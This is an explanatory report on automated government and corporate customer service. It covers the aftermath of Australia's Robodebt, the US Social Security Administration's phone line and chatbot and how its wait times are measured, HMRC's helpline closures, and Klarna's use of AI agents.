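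In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That November, the government stopped raising debts based only on averages, and the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. A 2022 Senate report, *Accountability and justice*, asked why the practice had ended only after the courts intervened, when the evidence against it had been clear for years.

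By then, the government had raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that there were 433,000 victims and that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, or about $2,000 each. A class action settled for $1.2 billion in 2020. About 125,000 people are due further compensation, and AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes a plan to exempt it from tax and income tests. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill for these payments in September 2026, almost seven years after averaging ended.

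Michigan's victims also had to rely on the courts. In 2022, the state's supreme court allowed a class action for damages to go ahead, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. By then, some victims had lived with a false accusation of fraud for nearly nine years.

### What the governments changed afterwards

Michigan brought people back into the process. In autumn 2015, the agency said employees would begin double-checking MiDAS's findings. The software stayed in use for years. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023) still listed replacing the "antiquated" system among the agency's plans.

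In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations and access for independent experts to the underlying rules. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit these decisions. It further recommended that departments identify important tribunal rulings and bring them to senior officials' attention, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. These last steps need few staff and could stop an agency from repeating an error after a tribunal has identified it.

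The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. Progress on those about automation has been slow. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. By July 2026, the government had only got as far as asking the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that month.

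Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and keep humans accountable, and would generally stop them from automating decisions that call for judgement, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* adds that the bill would create rights to review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to an article on Chaney's website (2026).

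In June 2026, Edward Santow, a former Australian human rights commissioner, and Sacher (2026) warned that a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would allow automated decisions with few safeguards. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reported that Parliament passed the bill in August amid denials about automation.

In *'Flawed and dangerous' welfare compliance reboot*, Brookes (2026) reported that some of the most severe automated penalties for jobseekers would also resume in late October 2026. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to apply the law and policy correctly. The employment department said it was introducing software changes, better guidance and training, but welfare advocates objected that it had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

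Some new systems may weaken even the last human channel. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes an automated assessment that neither a departmental reviewer nor the tribunal can replace with their own decision. They can only order a new assessment by the same system. That may help if someone entered the wrong information the first time, but if the rule is wrong, a person could win an appeal and receive the same decision again.

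## The US Social Security phone line

Centrelink's average speed of answer, a measure of waiting time, left out callers who hung up, which may be why it barely changed during Robodebt. At the US Social Security Administration (SSA), the same measure fell by three-quarters between January and September 2025, while the agency lost about an eighth of its staff. The SSA pays retirement, disability and survivor benefits to about 75 million people. Its national phone number received 93.5 million calls in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025).

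Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's figures and asked its Inspector General, an internal watchdog, to check them. In *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, December 2025), the auditors concluded that the published figures were accurate and that phone service had improved. They also found that about 25 million calls had ended without the caller getting any service.

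### From the chatbot to a callback

Since April 2025, an AI phone bot has answered calls and asked callers what they need, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, an article from AARP, the advocacy group for older Americans. The automated system can confirm someone's benefits, order a replacement Medicare card, report the status of a claim and answer 74 common questions. During office hours, callers who want an employee can say "agent".

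If the expected wait is longer than five minutes, callers hear this and can choose a callback, which lets them hang up and keep their place in the queue. When all the queues are full, callers hear a message to try again later and the line disconnects.

Callers who accept a callback may not get one. The system tries to reach each person three times. The agency cancels any callbacks it has not made by the end of the day, and those callers have to start again.

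| How calls ended, fiscal 2025 | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Automated system handled the call | 35 million | 37% |
| Employee called back | 24 million | 25% |
| Employee answered after a hold | 9 million | 10% |
| Abandoned | 23 million | 25% |
| Busy message | 3 million | 3% |

Employees and software together served 68 million callers, 65% more than the year before. Employees spoke to 33 million callers, while about 25 million calls ended in the queue or with a busy message, so more than four in ten attempts to reach an employee failed. The number of people who never got through is smaller, because some of the failed calls came from people who reached an employee on a later try.

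### How an hour's wait counts as zero

According to its description of the data, the Social Security Administration calculates the average speed of answer by dividing the total time calls spend in the queue by the number of calls its employees answer, leaving out abandoned calls. If a caller accepts the first offer of a callback, the agency records a wait of zero and does not count the time until the phone rings.

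Suppose ten people call. Three hold for 20 minutes each, and seven accept a callback and wait an hour. The average speed of answer is 6 minutes, but callers wait an average of 48 minutes to speak to somebody. If the callbacks took two hours instead of one, the average speed of answer would still be 6 minutes. It would fall if more people accepted callbacks, even if nobody got help any sooner.

The auditors published the real waits alongside the official measure:

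| Minutes | October 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer | 13 | 30 | 7 |
| Average wait for those who held | 51 | 100 | 19 |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 | 152 | 62 |

The audit does not combine the average wait on hold with the average wait for a callback, but its yearly totals allow an estimate. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who held and 23.8 million through callbacks. If the split was the same in September, the average wait that month was (9.3 × 19 + 23.8 × 62) ÷ 33.1, or about 50 minutes.

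The split between holding and callbacks may have been different in September. If callbacks count as zero minutes and people who held waited 19 minutes, an average of 7 minutes implies that about 37% of callers held, which lowers the estimate to 46 minutes. For the whole year, the average hold was 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*, and the average callback took 109 minutes. Together they give an average wait of about 95 minutes, compared with a published figure of 15.

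The auditors apparently made a similar calculation. Common Dreams, quoting The Washington Post, reports that a draft of the audit included a "total wait time" that averaged between 46 minutes and over two hours in 2025. That figure disappeared after the agency reviewed the draft.

The official measure is useful because it tracks what the agency describes as the time callers "actively" wait, and an hour free to do other things is better than an hour on hold. But the agency also used the number as if it covered the whole wait. In its response to the audit, *Inspector General Report Confirms Significant Customer Service Improvements at Social Security* (2025), the Social Security Administration claimed a cut in "the average wait time" from 30 minutes to 7, which the auditors had not reported.

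Warren's staff had tested the line in June 2025. In more than 50 calls, they reached a person less than half the time, after an average wait of 102 minutes, according to the Social Security War Room, a group of Senate Democrats. The auditors' figure for callers who held that month was 64.5 minutes. Warren's small sample overstated the typical hold, but its average was closer to the auditors' figure than the official average of 13.3 minutes was.

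### Abandoned and cancelled calls

The official average wait excludes time spent by callers who hang up before being answered. In fiscal 2025, these callers had waited between 22 and 38 minutes on average, depending on the month. The agency's count of 21.3 million calls abandoned in the queue also includes people who missed their callback and people whose callback the agency cancelled. The audit doesn't break down this total, so nobody outside the agency can tell how many callers gave up and how many the agency failed to call back.

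Cancelling callbacks at the end of the day probably also lowers the average callback time. Someone who calls at three in the afternoon and would have waited until the next morning never gets a callback, so the average leaves out that long wait.

Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, told AARP that she requested a callback that never came. She had closed her old bank account, and her benefit payments had stopped. The agency's website then locked her out because it did not recognise her middle initial. The nearest office that could help was a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A US senator's office eventually got the problem fixed.

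Other callbacks came much later than promised. KION, a Californian news outlet, describes a woman trying to help her 86-year-old mother claim survivor benefits. After three days without the promised calls, she was told to expect one within an hour, but the call came after six hours. The employee then could not make an appointment because the calendar was full. The agency had no figure for the median wait. It also kept no record of the estimates it gave callers, so the auditors could not check how often callbacks came on time.

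Callers abandoned 911,000 calls in the queue in September 2025, down from 3.4 million in January.

### What shortened the wait

Some of the improvement came from lower demand. A law that changed the benefits of more than 3.2 million people had caused a surge of calls between January and March 2025. By May, the average speed of answer had fallen from 29.7 minutes to 11.6, even though phone staff had dropped from about 4,500 to 4,100 over the same months.

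The agency credits the new phone platform it adopted in August 2024. The old one gave callers a busy message once about 12,000 were waiting, while some queues on the new one can hold 40,000. The extra capacity lets more people wait but doesn't get their calls answered. The platform's automation should help more, because each caller it satisfies is one fewer in the queue.

The auditors report that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal 2025. These figures overstate the growth because, until April 2025, the Social Security Administration counted each automated response as a call, so someone who asked about a replacement card and then about office locations counted twice. After the correction, the count fell to about 2 million a month, partly because those months were quieter. The fiscal 2024 figure is also uncertain, since a data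 table the agency sent to Congress in June 2026 implies nearly a million automated calls a month early in that fiscal year. Automated calls roughly doubled or rose almost sevenfold, depending on which starting figure is right.

The effect of extra staff is easier to see. The agency had about 4,700 people available for the national number in October 2024 and just over 4,000 in June 2025. In July, it began assigning about 1,000 field-office employees to the phones each day, which increased the phone staff by 24%. The average speed of answer fell by 44% in a month, from 13.3 minutes to 7.5. The average hold time fell from over an hour in June to about 22 minutes in August. The waiting formula predicts a steep fall like this when a team is near its limit.

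### The work left behind

The employees who moved to the phones could not do their usual work on those days. Managers told the auditors that they had seen no major problems in the field offices, but the auditors did not check.

In *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, Romig and O'Connor (2026) acknowledge that the agency had some success in shortening hold times, but argue that other work suffered seriously as a result. The agency lost about 7,500 employees in the year to January 2026, including more than 3,000 who served visitors and callers.

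The agency's own table shows part of the trade. It covers the first seven months of each fiscal year:

| Calls answered by employees, October–April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National number | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
| Field offices | 14.7 million | 15.3 million | 11.8 million |
| Total | 31.0 million | 32.8 million | 34.7 million |

Over two years, employees answered 40% more calls on the national number and 20% fewer at field offices, for an overall gain of about 12%. That is still an achievement with fewer staff, but the gain is much smaller than the increase on the national number alone.

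Field offices also do work that a phone call can't finish. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Social Security has gotten worse under Trump* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the offices had 12 million unfinished transactions at the end of 2025. An employee in Montana explained that staff used to process pay stubs and disability applications between calls, and that this work piled up once the phones rang constantly. Staff had been making use of time that looks wasted in a staffing model.

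The average wait in the office's waiting room fell by 30% over two years, to 20.8 minutes, while the number of appointments rose from about 1 million to 5.6 million in the same seven months. People with appointments do much of their waiting before they come to the office. Romig and O'Connor report that most retirees and survivors had to wait longer than a month for theirs in August 2025.

The backlog at the processing centres, which handle complicated cases and back payments, fell from about 6.2 million items in April 2025 to 4.9 million in April 2026, below its level two years earlier. Employees worked overtime to reduce it, though one told the Post that rushing was causing errors she had no time to fix.

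At disability hearings, judges can overturn a refusal of benefits. The number of people waiting for a decision grew by more than 73,000 between January 2025 and February 2026, to nearly 344,000. Yet the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* shows the average time for a hearing decision falling from 342 days in fiscal 2024 to 284 in fiscal 2025. The average covers only people who have received a decision, so it can fall even as more people wait.

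The phone reassignments can explain only part of the hearings backlog. The agency lost 13% of its judges in a year, and it also decided initial claims faster, which probably led people to appeal sooner. But senators investigating the reassignments found that some of the people sent to the phones came from disability adjudication (Willing, 2026, *U.S. Senators Investigate Social Security Agency Customer Service Disruption*).

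### Whether the person who answered could help

The senators also wrote that reassigned employees were reportedly getting three hours of training instead of the promised eight. One employee told the Post that some colleagues got four hours on work that should have taken six months to learn. Other employees said that managers told phone staff to keep calls under seven minutes, and that some callers got wrong information. The agency responded that it matched training to experience and reviewed the reassigned employees' work.

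In the agency's post-call survey, 87% of the people who answered the question said their issue was resolved on the first contact. Those people may not be typical of callers, and a caller may find out only weeks later that the answer was wrong.

Even well-trained staff could lack the authority to help. An employee in Indiana described a call from a 75-year-old man who could not drive after a stroke. He had changed banks and had not received his benefit for two or three months. A new anti-fraud policy required people to change their bank details online or in person, and he could do neither. The employee could only suggest that he find a relative with a computer or call his bank, yet the agency's statistics would count the call as answered.

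### Getting past the bot

John McGing, a former Social Security employee, called the line on his son's behalf to ask how to avoid being overpaid. According to KFF Health News' *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*, the bot kept giving him stock answers to other questions, and pressing keys did nothing. He reached an employee only when the software apparently malfunctioned. Officials from the previous administration told KFF Health News they had tested such a bot but wanted to clean up its underlying information before introducing it.

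AARP made about 25 test calls in late 2025. On some, the bot could not answer basic questions about benefits for spouses and survivors. On others, it confused Social Security with Supplemental Security Income, a separate benefit for people with little money. A client of a Philadelphia legal aid group asked whether the agency had processed a challenge to an overpayment, and the bot responded with information about railroad pensions. The bot hung up on other clients after treating their questions as answered.

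Kristen Dama, a lawyer at the group, also said the bot had improved dramatically since its introduction. All these accounts date from 2025, and a better language model could fix many of the faults. It would help less with clients who have cognitive problems or don't know what to ask. Dama thinks these clients need a trained person. In a statement quoted in *Terrible Service* (2025), the agency objected to similar reporting by the Post, calling the examples "cherry-picked".

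Better evidence is hard to get because callers who dealt only with the automated system never received the post-call survey. The agency collects comments about automation through its website, which people who struggle with websites are unlikely to use. The agency counts a call as abandoned in the automated system only if the caller disconnected without giving a response or completing a task, so someone who got an irrelevant answer and hung up may count as served.

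The bot's share of calls also depends on whether the agency divides by callers served or calls received. In June 2026, the Social Security Administration (2026) said that automation handled nearly 40% of calls. Between October 2025 and April 2026, it handled 13.2 million calls, which is 37% of the callers served but only 27% of the calls received. The 27% figure better indicates how often a caller's contact with the agency ends with the software.

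### The measures the agency withdrew

The agency briefly published most of these waits. In March 2025, it added 13 more phone measures, including the average hold and the average wait for a callback. In April, it added live waiting times, updated every two minutes. Kornfield and Natanson (2025) reported in June that the live data was gone. By July, the agency had removed all its phone measures except the average speed of answer and a few figures on calls served, automation and answer times.

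The commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told lawmakers that the waiting times were "discouraging" and might stop people from calling. Someone who sees a two-hour wait could give up on an urgent problem. But the agency itself says, in describing its historical data, that people can use such figures to choose when to call. A live waiting time would help them do that, unlike an average that counts callbacks as zero.

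The auditors found that the agency had chosen its measures based on the preferences of its leaders, and it had five leaders in one fiscal year. The agency later restored some measures. According to Romig and O'Connor, as of March 2026 it still did not publish how long people waited on hold, for a callback or for an appointment.

### The agency's case in 2026

Bisignano made his case to Congress in June 2026. He told the Associated Press that people could use technology on the phone or "talk to somebody", according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). The agency's figures for October to April show an average speed of answer of 8.4 minutes, down from 34 minutes two years earlier. The share of calls answered rose from 54.7% to 75%, while the number of calls received hardly changed.

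The Social Security Administration (2026) then reported even lower figures, with an average speed of answer of 0.6 minutes for July and no busy messages in the previous four months. The average for all of fiscal 2026 was 5.6 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026).

The agency has compared these results with several different baselines. The average for the whole of fiscal 2024 was 27.6 minutes. The August announcement of the July figure used 34 minutes, the average for only the first seven months of that year. In May, the Social Security Administration's *A Year of Progress* (2026) used 42 minutes, which the audit shows was the average for the worst month. The choice of baseline makes little difference to the conclusion, because 0.6 minutes is 95% lower than even the 12-minute average in the best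 month of fiscal 2024.

An average of 0.6 minutes could mean that nearly everyone got through in 36 seconds, but the average would be the same if 5% of callers held for 12 minutes and the other 95% waited hours for a callback. The first explanation fits better with the higher answer rate and the absence of busy messages, and the system offers callbacks only when it expects a wait of more than five minutes. Publishing the number of callbacks and how long they took would show which explanation is right.

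The audit supports the agency's claim that phone service improved during fiscal 2025. Callers spent less time waiting on hold and for callbacks, and fewer gave up. The audit provides weaker support for the reported 65% increase in callers served, because the auditors did not check the previous year's data and the agency had overcounted automated calls until April. It does not support the claim that callers waited an average of 7 minutes, and it cannot confirm anything about 2026.

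### Fewer staff and more automation

The agency had 56,645 full-time permanent employees in fiscal 2024 and 48,430 in April 2026. It hired fewer than 100 people in 2025. Romig and O'Connor cite reports that it planned to add 1,000 employees in 2026, including at least 700 in customer service, but it was unclear whether this would be a net increase after departures. About 5,000 people leave in a typical year, and a new claims representative usually needs two years to learn the job.

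The agency is automating more of the work. By June 2026, software had processed over 340,000 Medicare claims from application to decision, and the agency was extending this to some retirement claims. By October, everyone who called a field office had an automated option. The agency also wants to match callers with employees who know their type of problem, which could partly make up for employees' thin training.

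Social Security's leaders hoped to halve visits to field offices in 2026. Britain's tax authority had already tried to move people online by closing phone lines. For someone like the man in Indiana, though, the field office is the fallback when the phone and the website fail. The agency has sent mobile teams to remote parts of Alaska, according to Newsroom America's *Social Security Expands Phone, Online and Mobile Services for Alaska* (2026). Such teams could help people in Dolores Taylor's position if the teams visit often enough.

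The agency projected 37 million automated calls on the national number in fiscal 2026, but after seven months it was on course for about 23 million. The agency may have based the projection on the previous year's inflated count. If the bot handles fewer calls than planned, the agency will have to keep the borrowed staff on the phones, hire more people or let waits grow again.

For fiscal 2027, the agency aims to reduce the average speed of answer to 3 minutes and to answer 75% of calls within ten minutes. In fiscal 2025, it answered only 13.9% within ten minutes. Callbacks made up 72% of the calls that employees answered that year, so the ten-minute measure apparently does not count them as immediate answers. The agency could reach the three-minute target by persuading more people to accept callbacks, but its employees would have to speak to people sooner to reach the ten-minute target.

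## Britain's tax helpline: what happened when the phones were closed

In June 2023, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, closed its self-assessment helpline for three months and told callers to go online. Self-employed people, landlords and others use self-assessment to report their own income. The US Social Security Administration, by contrast, put software in front of its phone line but kept the line open.

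HMRC's online services at the time were mostly tax accounts, an app, forms and guidance pages, rather than AI. HMRC also had a simple chatbot, the digital assistant, which tried to match a question to the right page and could offer a webchat with a human adviser. People used the chatbot 4.5 million times in the first 11 months of 2023–24, but opened their tax accounts and the app 228 million times, according to *Customer service* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The closure can show what happens when an organisation removes a human channel, but it provides little evidence of how well modern AI could replace one.

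### Three months without a helpline

HMRC gave two working days' notice before temporarily closing its Self Assessment helpline. According to Tax Journal's *HMRC response to SA helpline temporary closure isn't good enough*, HMRC said the closure would free about 350 advisers for urgent enquiries and post. It chose a quiet season, since tax returns are not due until 31 January. HMRC's *Self Assessment ‘seasonal’ line closure screening equality impact assessment* (2023) noted that 97% of Self Assessment taxpayers already filed online.

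From 12 June to 3 September, most callers heard a recorded message before the line disconnected. HMRC still connected people calling about a bereavement to an adviser. Anyone who needed help with the website, or extra support because of their health or circumstances, had to call a separate line, the Online Services Helpdesk.

In its evaluation of the closure, HMRC (2024) reported that the helpdesk answered 75.3% of attempts to reach an adviser overall, but only half in the third week. The specialist team for people who needed extra support answered 88.2% of the calls transferred to it. If the helpdesk answered those people's calls at the same rate as everyone else's, about two-thirds of their attempts (0.753 × 0.882 ≈ 0.66) would have got through both stages.

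The closed line received 660,000 calls. Over the same period a year earlier, 864,000 self-assessment calls had reached the queue for an adviser. During the closure, advisers received about 357,000 extra contacts by other routes: 216,000 webchats, 106,000 calls to the helpdesk and an estimated 35,000 calls to other helplines. About 41% of the previous year's demand for a human therefore moved to another human channel, and the other 507,000 contacts do not appear in HMRC's figures.

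Some of those people did go online. Views of self-assessment pages on the government's website were 42% higher than in the previous summer, after growing by 1% in the two months before the closure. This is the best evidence that the closure changed where people looked for help. Use of online tax accounts grew by 26%, slightly more than the 22% before the closure, and growth in use of the app slowed from 80% to 71%. Use of the chatbot doubled in the first week, but over the summer 68% of its conversations led to a request for a human, up from 52%.

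Page views don't show whether readers found an answer, and HMRC could not follow people from the phone to the website, so it does not know how many solved their problem and how many gave up. Calls in September were 12% higher than a year earlier, so some people probably waited to call. Others turned to organisations that advise vulnerable taxpayers, which told the National Audit Office that calls to their own helplines had risen sharply. LITRG, a group within the Chartered Institute of Taxation that represents people on low incomes, pointed out that the evaluation did not mention whether more people had written letters instead. HMRC was already texting callers about its online services, so it could have asked a random sample of them whether they had got an answer.

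HMRC found no sign that the closure had stopped people from filing or paying. Taxpayers filed 1.75 million returns while the line was closed, more than in the same period in any of the previous three years. But someone who could not get help in July still had until January to file, and the evaluation did not check whether the returns were correct.

One clear benefit of the closure was that the advisers who moved to other work helped HMRC process 373,000 more cases of overpaid tax than in the previous summer. Repayments rose by 26%, though they had already been growing by 11%. Before the closure, about a fifth of calls to the helpline were from people chasing a repayment, and these calls fell back to the previous year's level once the helpline reopened. Repaying people removes their reason for calling, which a chatbot that only explains the delay cannot do.

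### Callers who rang straight back

A second trial gives better evidence, because HMRC tracked what the same callers did next. From 11 December 2023 to the January deadline, the self-assessment line took only priority queries, such as those about filing, payments and repayments, and calls from people who were vulnerable or could not use online services. If the phone system recognised another kind of query, it played a message, sent a text and ended the call.

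HMRC ended 113,000 calls this way. It found that 61% of them led to another call to the same line within five working days, most of them within five minutes. Few people can have seriously tried to solve a tax problem online in that time. The other 39% may have gone online, called a different number or given up.

HMRC also listened to calls and found signs that some advisers were ignoring the restriction and helping people with non-priority queries instead of sending them to the website. Such queries made up 29% of answered calls, the same share as the year before. The average wait on the line rose from 28 minutes to 36, partly because HMRC had fewer staff to assign to it.

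### A plan that lasted one day

On 19 March 2024, HMRC published its evaluation and announced lasting restrictions. *HMRC reverses planned helpline changes*, an article from the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, lists them. The self-assessment line would close every year from April to September and take only priority queries from October to March. The line for value-added tax would open only on the five business days up to each monthly filing deadline, and the line for tax deducted from wages would stop taking calls about refunds.

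After an outcry from tax and business groups, HMRC (2024) halted the whole plan on 20 March. Its chief executive, Jim Harra, said the pace of change "needs to match the public appetite" for dealing with tax online. The critics mainly objected that the online services could not yet do enough, and HMRC had not sought their views when it evaluated the trials.

The reversal kept the lines open but added no staff to answer them. HMRC had been counting on the restrictions to free about 520 staff, and by the end of April the Treasury had not decided whether to pay for more. Longer queues are harder to notice and oppose than a planned closure because nobody has to announce them.

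### Fewer calls, but not much less work

HMRC had expected the move online to reduce the number of advisers it needed. The National Audit Office compared that expectation with what happened. Except for staffing, its figures for 2023–24 are projected from 11 months of data.

| | 2019–20 | 2022–23 | 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 45.4 million | 38.3 million | 36.5 million |
| Ended after a message about other services | 11.0 million | 9.5 million | 12.3 million |
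| Answered by an adviser | 26.3 million | 20.5 million | 16.3 million |
| Average adviser time per answered call | 11.4 minutes | 13.8 minutes | 15.1 minutes |
| Total adviser time on calls | 5.0 million hours | 4.7 million hours | 4.1 million hours |
| Frontline customer service staff | 20,000 | 19,400 | 18,200 |

Calls fell by about a fifth in four years, only partly because of online services. Over the same period, contacts by phone and letter about benefits and tax credits fell from 10.1 million to 4.7 million, mainly because another department was taking over most tax credit claimants. Closing phone lines probably reduced calls as well. The number of income taxpayers grew by 10% between 2019–20 and 2022–23, which would have tended to increase calls.

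Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, advisers answered 22% fewer calls, but the average call took 21% longer, so their total time on calls fell by only 6% (0.78 × 1.21 ≈ 0.94). The calls left for staff were harder, as in the invented benefit office. Advisers may also have become less efficient, or callers who finally got through may have raised several issues at once.

Of individuals who had used both the phone and online services, 69% said they phoned because they could not resolve their issue online. The auditors asked the digital assistant 53 routine questions, and it fully resolved about half. It did poorly on subjects such as tax on several jobs or on income from abroad.

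HMRC estimated that 66% of calls could have been dealt with online, but did not consider whether the callers could use its online services. It also classed 72% of calls as "failure demand", which includes calls caused by its own delays and errors or by customers' mistakes, and calls to check on progress. An online service can prevent some of these calls by showing people their case's progress, but HMRC's often did not.

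Average waits rose from 5 minutes in 2018–19 to nearly 23 minutes in 2023–24. Frontline staff numbers had fallen by only 9% by then, mostly in the department that handled tax credits, and by 4% in personal tax. Longer calls, more sick leave and a backlog of post also reduced the time available for answering the phone. Delays in handling post led more people to call about their letters, which left even less time for the post.

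The government had doubled the annual savings it wanted from customer service to £149 million, and HMRC planned to cut its frontline staff by 14% in 2024–25 alone. In January 2024, HMRC estimated that unless it became more efficient or reduced demand within a year, it would have 4,150 fewer staff than it needed, a shortfall of 23%. Even if every planned improvement succeeded, it would still be about 950 people short.

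The auditors called this approach "too aggressive". They recommended that HMRC plan staff reductions only after a new service had taken effect and HMRC could confidently estimate the benefit. Following that advice means paying for the online service and the old team at the same time, which is hard when the savings are already in the budget.

Some online services did produce real savings. HMRC moved child benefit claims online in 2023, after designing the system for complex cases first. By March 2024, people were making 79% of claims online, and the simplest claims were paid about three days after application instead of 20.

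### Whether HMRC ran the phones down on purpose

In January 2025, the Public Accounts Committee, a committee of MPs that scrutinises public spending, published *HMRC Customer Service and Accounts*. The committee accused HMRC of being "too willing to let its telephone services fail" in the hope of forcing people online, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC rejects recommendations to improve customer service performance*.

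The MPs particularly objected to HMRC's practice of cutting people off without warning after 70 minutes on hold. HMRC cut off 6,875 calls this way in 2022–23 and 43,690 in the first 11 months of 2023–24. Callers abandoned far more calls themselves while queuing, about 4.9 million at that year's rate, or roughly a hundred for every one that HMRC cut off.

The BBC's *HMRC denies 'deliberately poor' phone service* reported that Harra called the committee's claims "completely baseless" and said waits had fallen by 17 minutes since April 2024. But the committee's figures covered the year before that, so the later improvement cannot explain the poor service. HMRC maintained its denial in its formal response and rejected three of the committee's nine recommendations.

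HMRC deliberately restricted some phone lines and said it did so partly to move people online. The evidence that it also deliberately made people wait on the lines it kept open is weaker. In 2023–24, it spent an additional £36 million on about 1,000 temporary customer service staff, taking £20 million of that from its modernisation budget. It would have had little reason to do this if it wanted its phone service to fail. A shortage of staff explains most of the waiting, though HMRC seems to have accepted the shortage more readily because it expected people to move online.

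### More money and better answer rates

In May 2024, hours after the auditors published their report, the government gave HMRC another £51 million for its helplines, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*. Callers' attempts to reach an adviser succeeded 66.4% of the time in 2023–24, 71.5% the next year and 85.1% in 2025–26. HMRC had last met an annual phone target in 2017–18. HMRC says the average wait, excluding the recorded messages callers hear first, fell from 18 minutes 38 seconds in 2024–25 to 12 minutes 35 seconds in 2025–26.

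The funding may not explain all of the improvement, because more people were also going online. Tax Adviser's *Technical Newsdesk* (2026) reports that the app had 7.6 million users by 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. Nobody ran a comparison that could separate the two effects.

Moving staff between phones and post also affected service. Between April and June 2025, HMRC answered 83.7% of attempts to reach an adviser, up from 57.5% a year earlier. But the share of post it dealt with within 15 working days fell from 77.1% to 69.5%. HMRC blamed this on moving staff from post to calls, according to *HMRC is taking longer to respond to post* by ICAEW, the accountancy body for England and Wales. In summer 2023, HMRC had done the opposite, closing a phone line to catch up on paperwork.

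HMRC met its phone target in 2025–26 but missed its other four customer service targets, two of them narrowly, according to Tax Adviser's *HMRC data shows mixed results* (2026). ICAEW's *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026) reported that a survey of taxpayers and their agents also suggested service quality was still below the expected standard.

HMRC appointed its first Chief AI Officer in April 2026. Tax Journal's *HMRC's annual report for 2025/26* highlights the use of AI in tax collection, such as choosing which cases to investigate. A better chatbot could probably answer many of the questions that the digital assistant couldn't in 2023, but users would still need a reliable way to reach a person. In 2024, HMRC told the auditors that the assistant could pass people to a webchat adviser when one was available. During the summer closure, advisers handled 74% of requests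 for a self-assessment webchat, but only 31% of requests for the technical support webchat. HMRC had allowed only a short queue for technical support, and the other 69% of requests got a busy message.

HMRC wants 90% of its interactions with customers to be digital by 2030, up from 78% in 2025–26. It also has to make £886 million of efficiency savings by 2028–29, about 15% of its planned spending and a larger share than any other department has to save, according to the National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26* (2026). HMRC is therefore likely to face renewed pressure to cut advisers before call numbers fall.

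## Klarna and the return of human customer service agents

Klarna is a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. It should have a stronger reason than HMRC to keep its human agents, because its customers can usually pay by card instead, while taxpayers can't move to another tax authority. In 2024, Klarna became the best-known example of a company using AI to replace customer service staff. The AI's share of customer chats did not fall when Klarna started recruiting human agents, although many news outlets reported in 2025 that the company was going back to humans.

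### What Klarna changed

Klarna stopped hiring anyone except engineers in December 2023, intending AI to do some of the work, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*. In February 2024, it launched an assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, CX Today reports. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and cut the time to resolve a customer's problem from 11 minutes to under 2.

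Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the 700 agents worked for outside companies, which moved them to other clients, so Klarna had not laid them off, according to CX Dive, a trade publication. Klarna's own workforce also shrank, by about 22% in the first year of the hiring freeze, according to heise online's *Payment service provider Klarna has not been hiring for a year*. By the end of 2025, it was 49% smaller than in 2022, Klarna reported. These figures exclude the outsourced agents, so they don't show how many people were left to answer customers.

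In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the cost-cutting had gone too far. He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). He wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. Klarna was trying out a new kind of agent who could work flexibly from home, "in an Uber type of setup". The pilot had two agents, according to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025).

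The plan would mainly change which human agents customers reached. Siemiatkowski hoped the new agents would eventually replace the "few thousand" outsourced ones Klarna still used. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents.

Meanwhile, the AI was doing more work. A week after the Bloomberg interview, Kantrowitz (2025) reported in *Klarna CEO* that it still handled two-thirds of chats and did the work of about 800 people. It could now explain why Klarna had refused someone a service, which it could not do at first. The company's estimate of the AI's work rose to the equivalent of 853 agents by November 2025 (CXM, 2025) and was about the same in February 2026. In November 2026, Klarna gave a small group of users an assistant that also handles returns and bookings, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its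 AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026).

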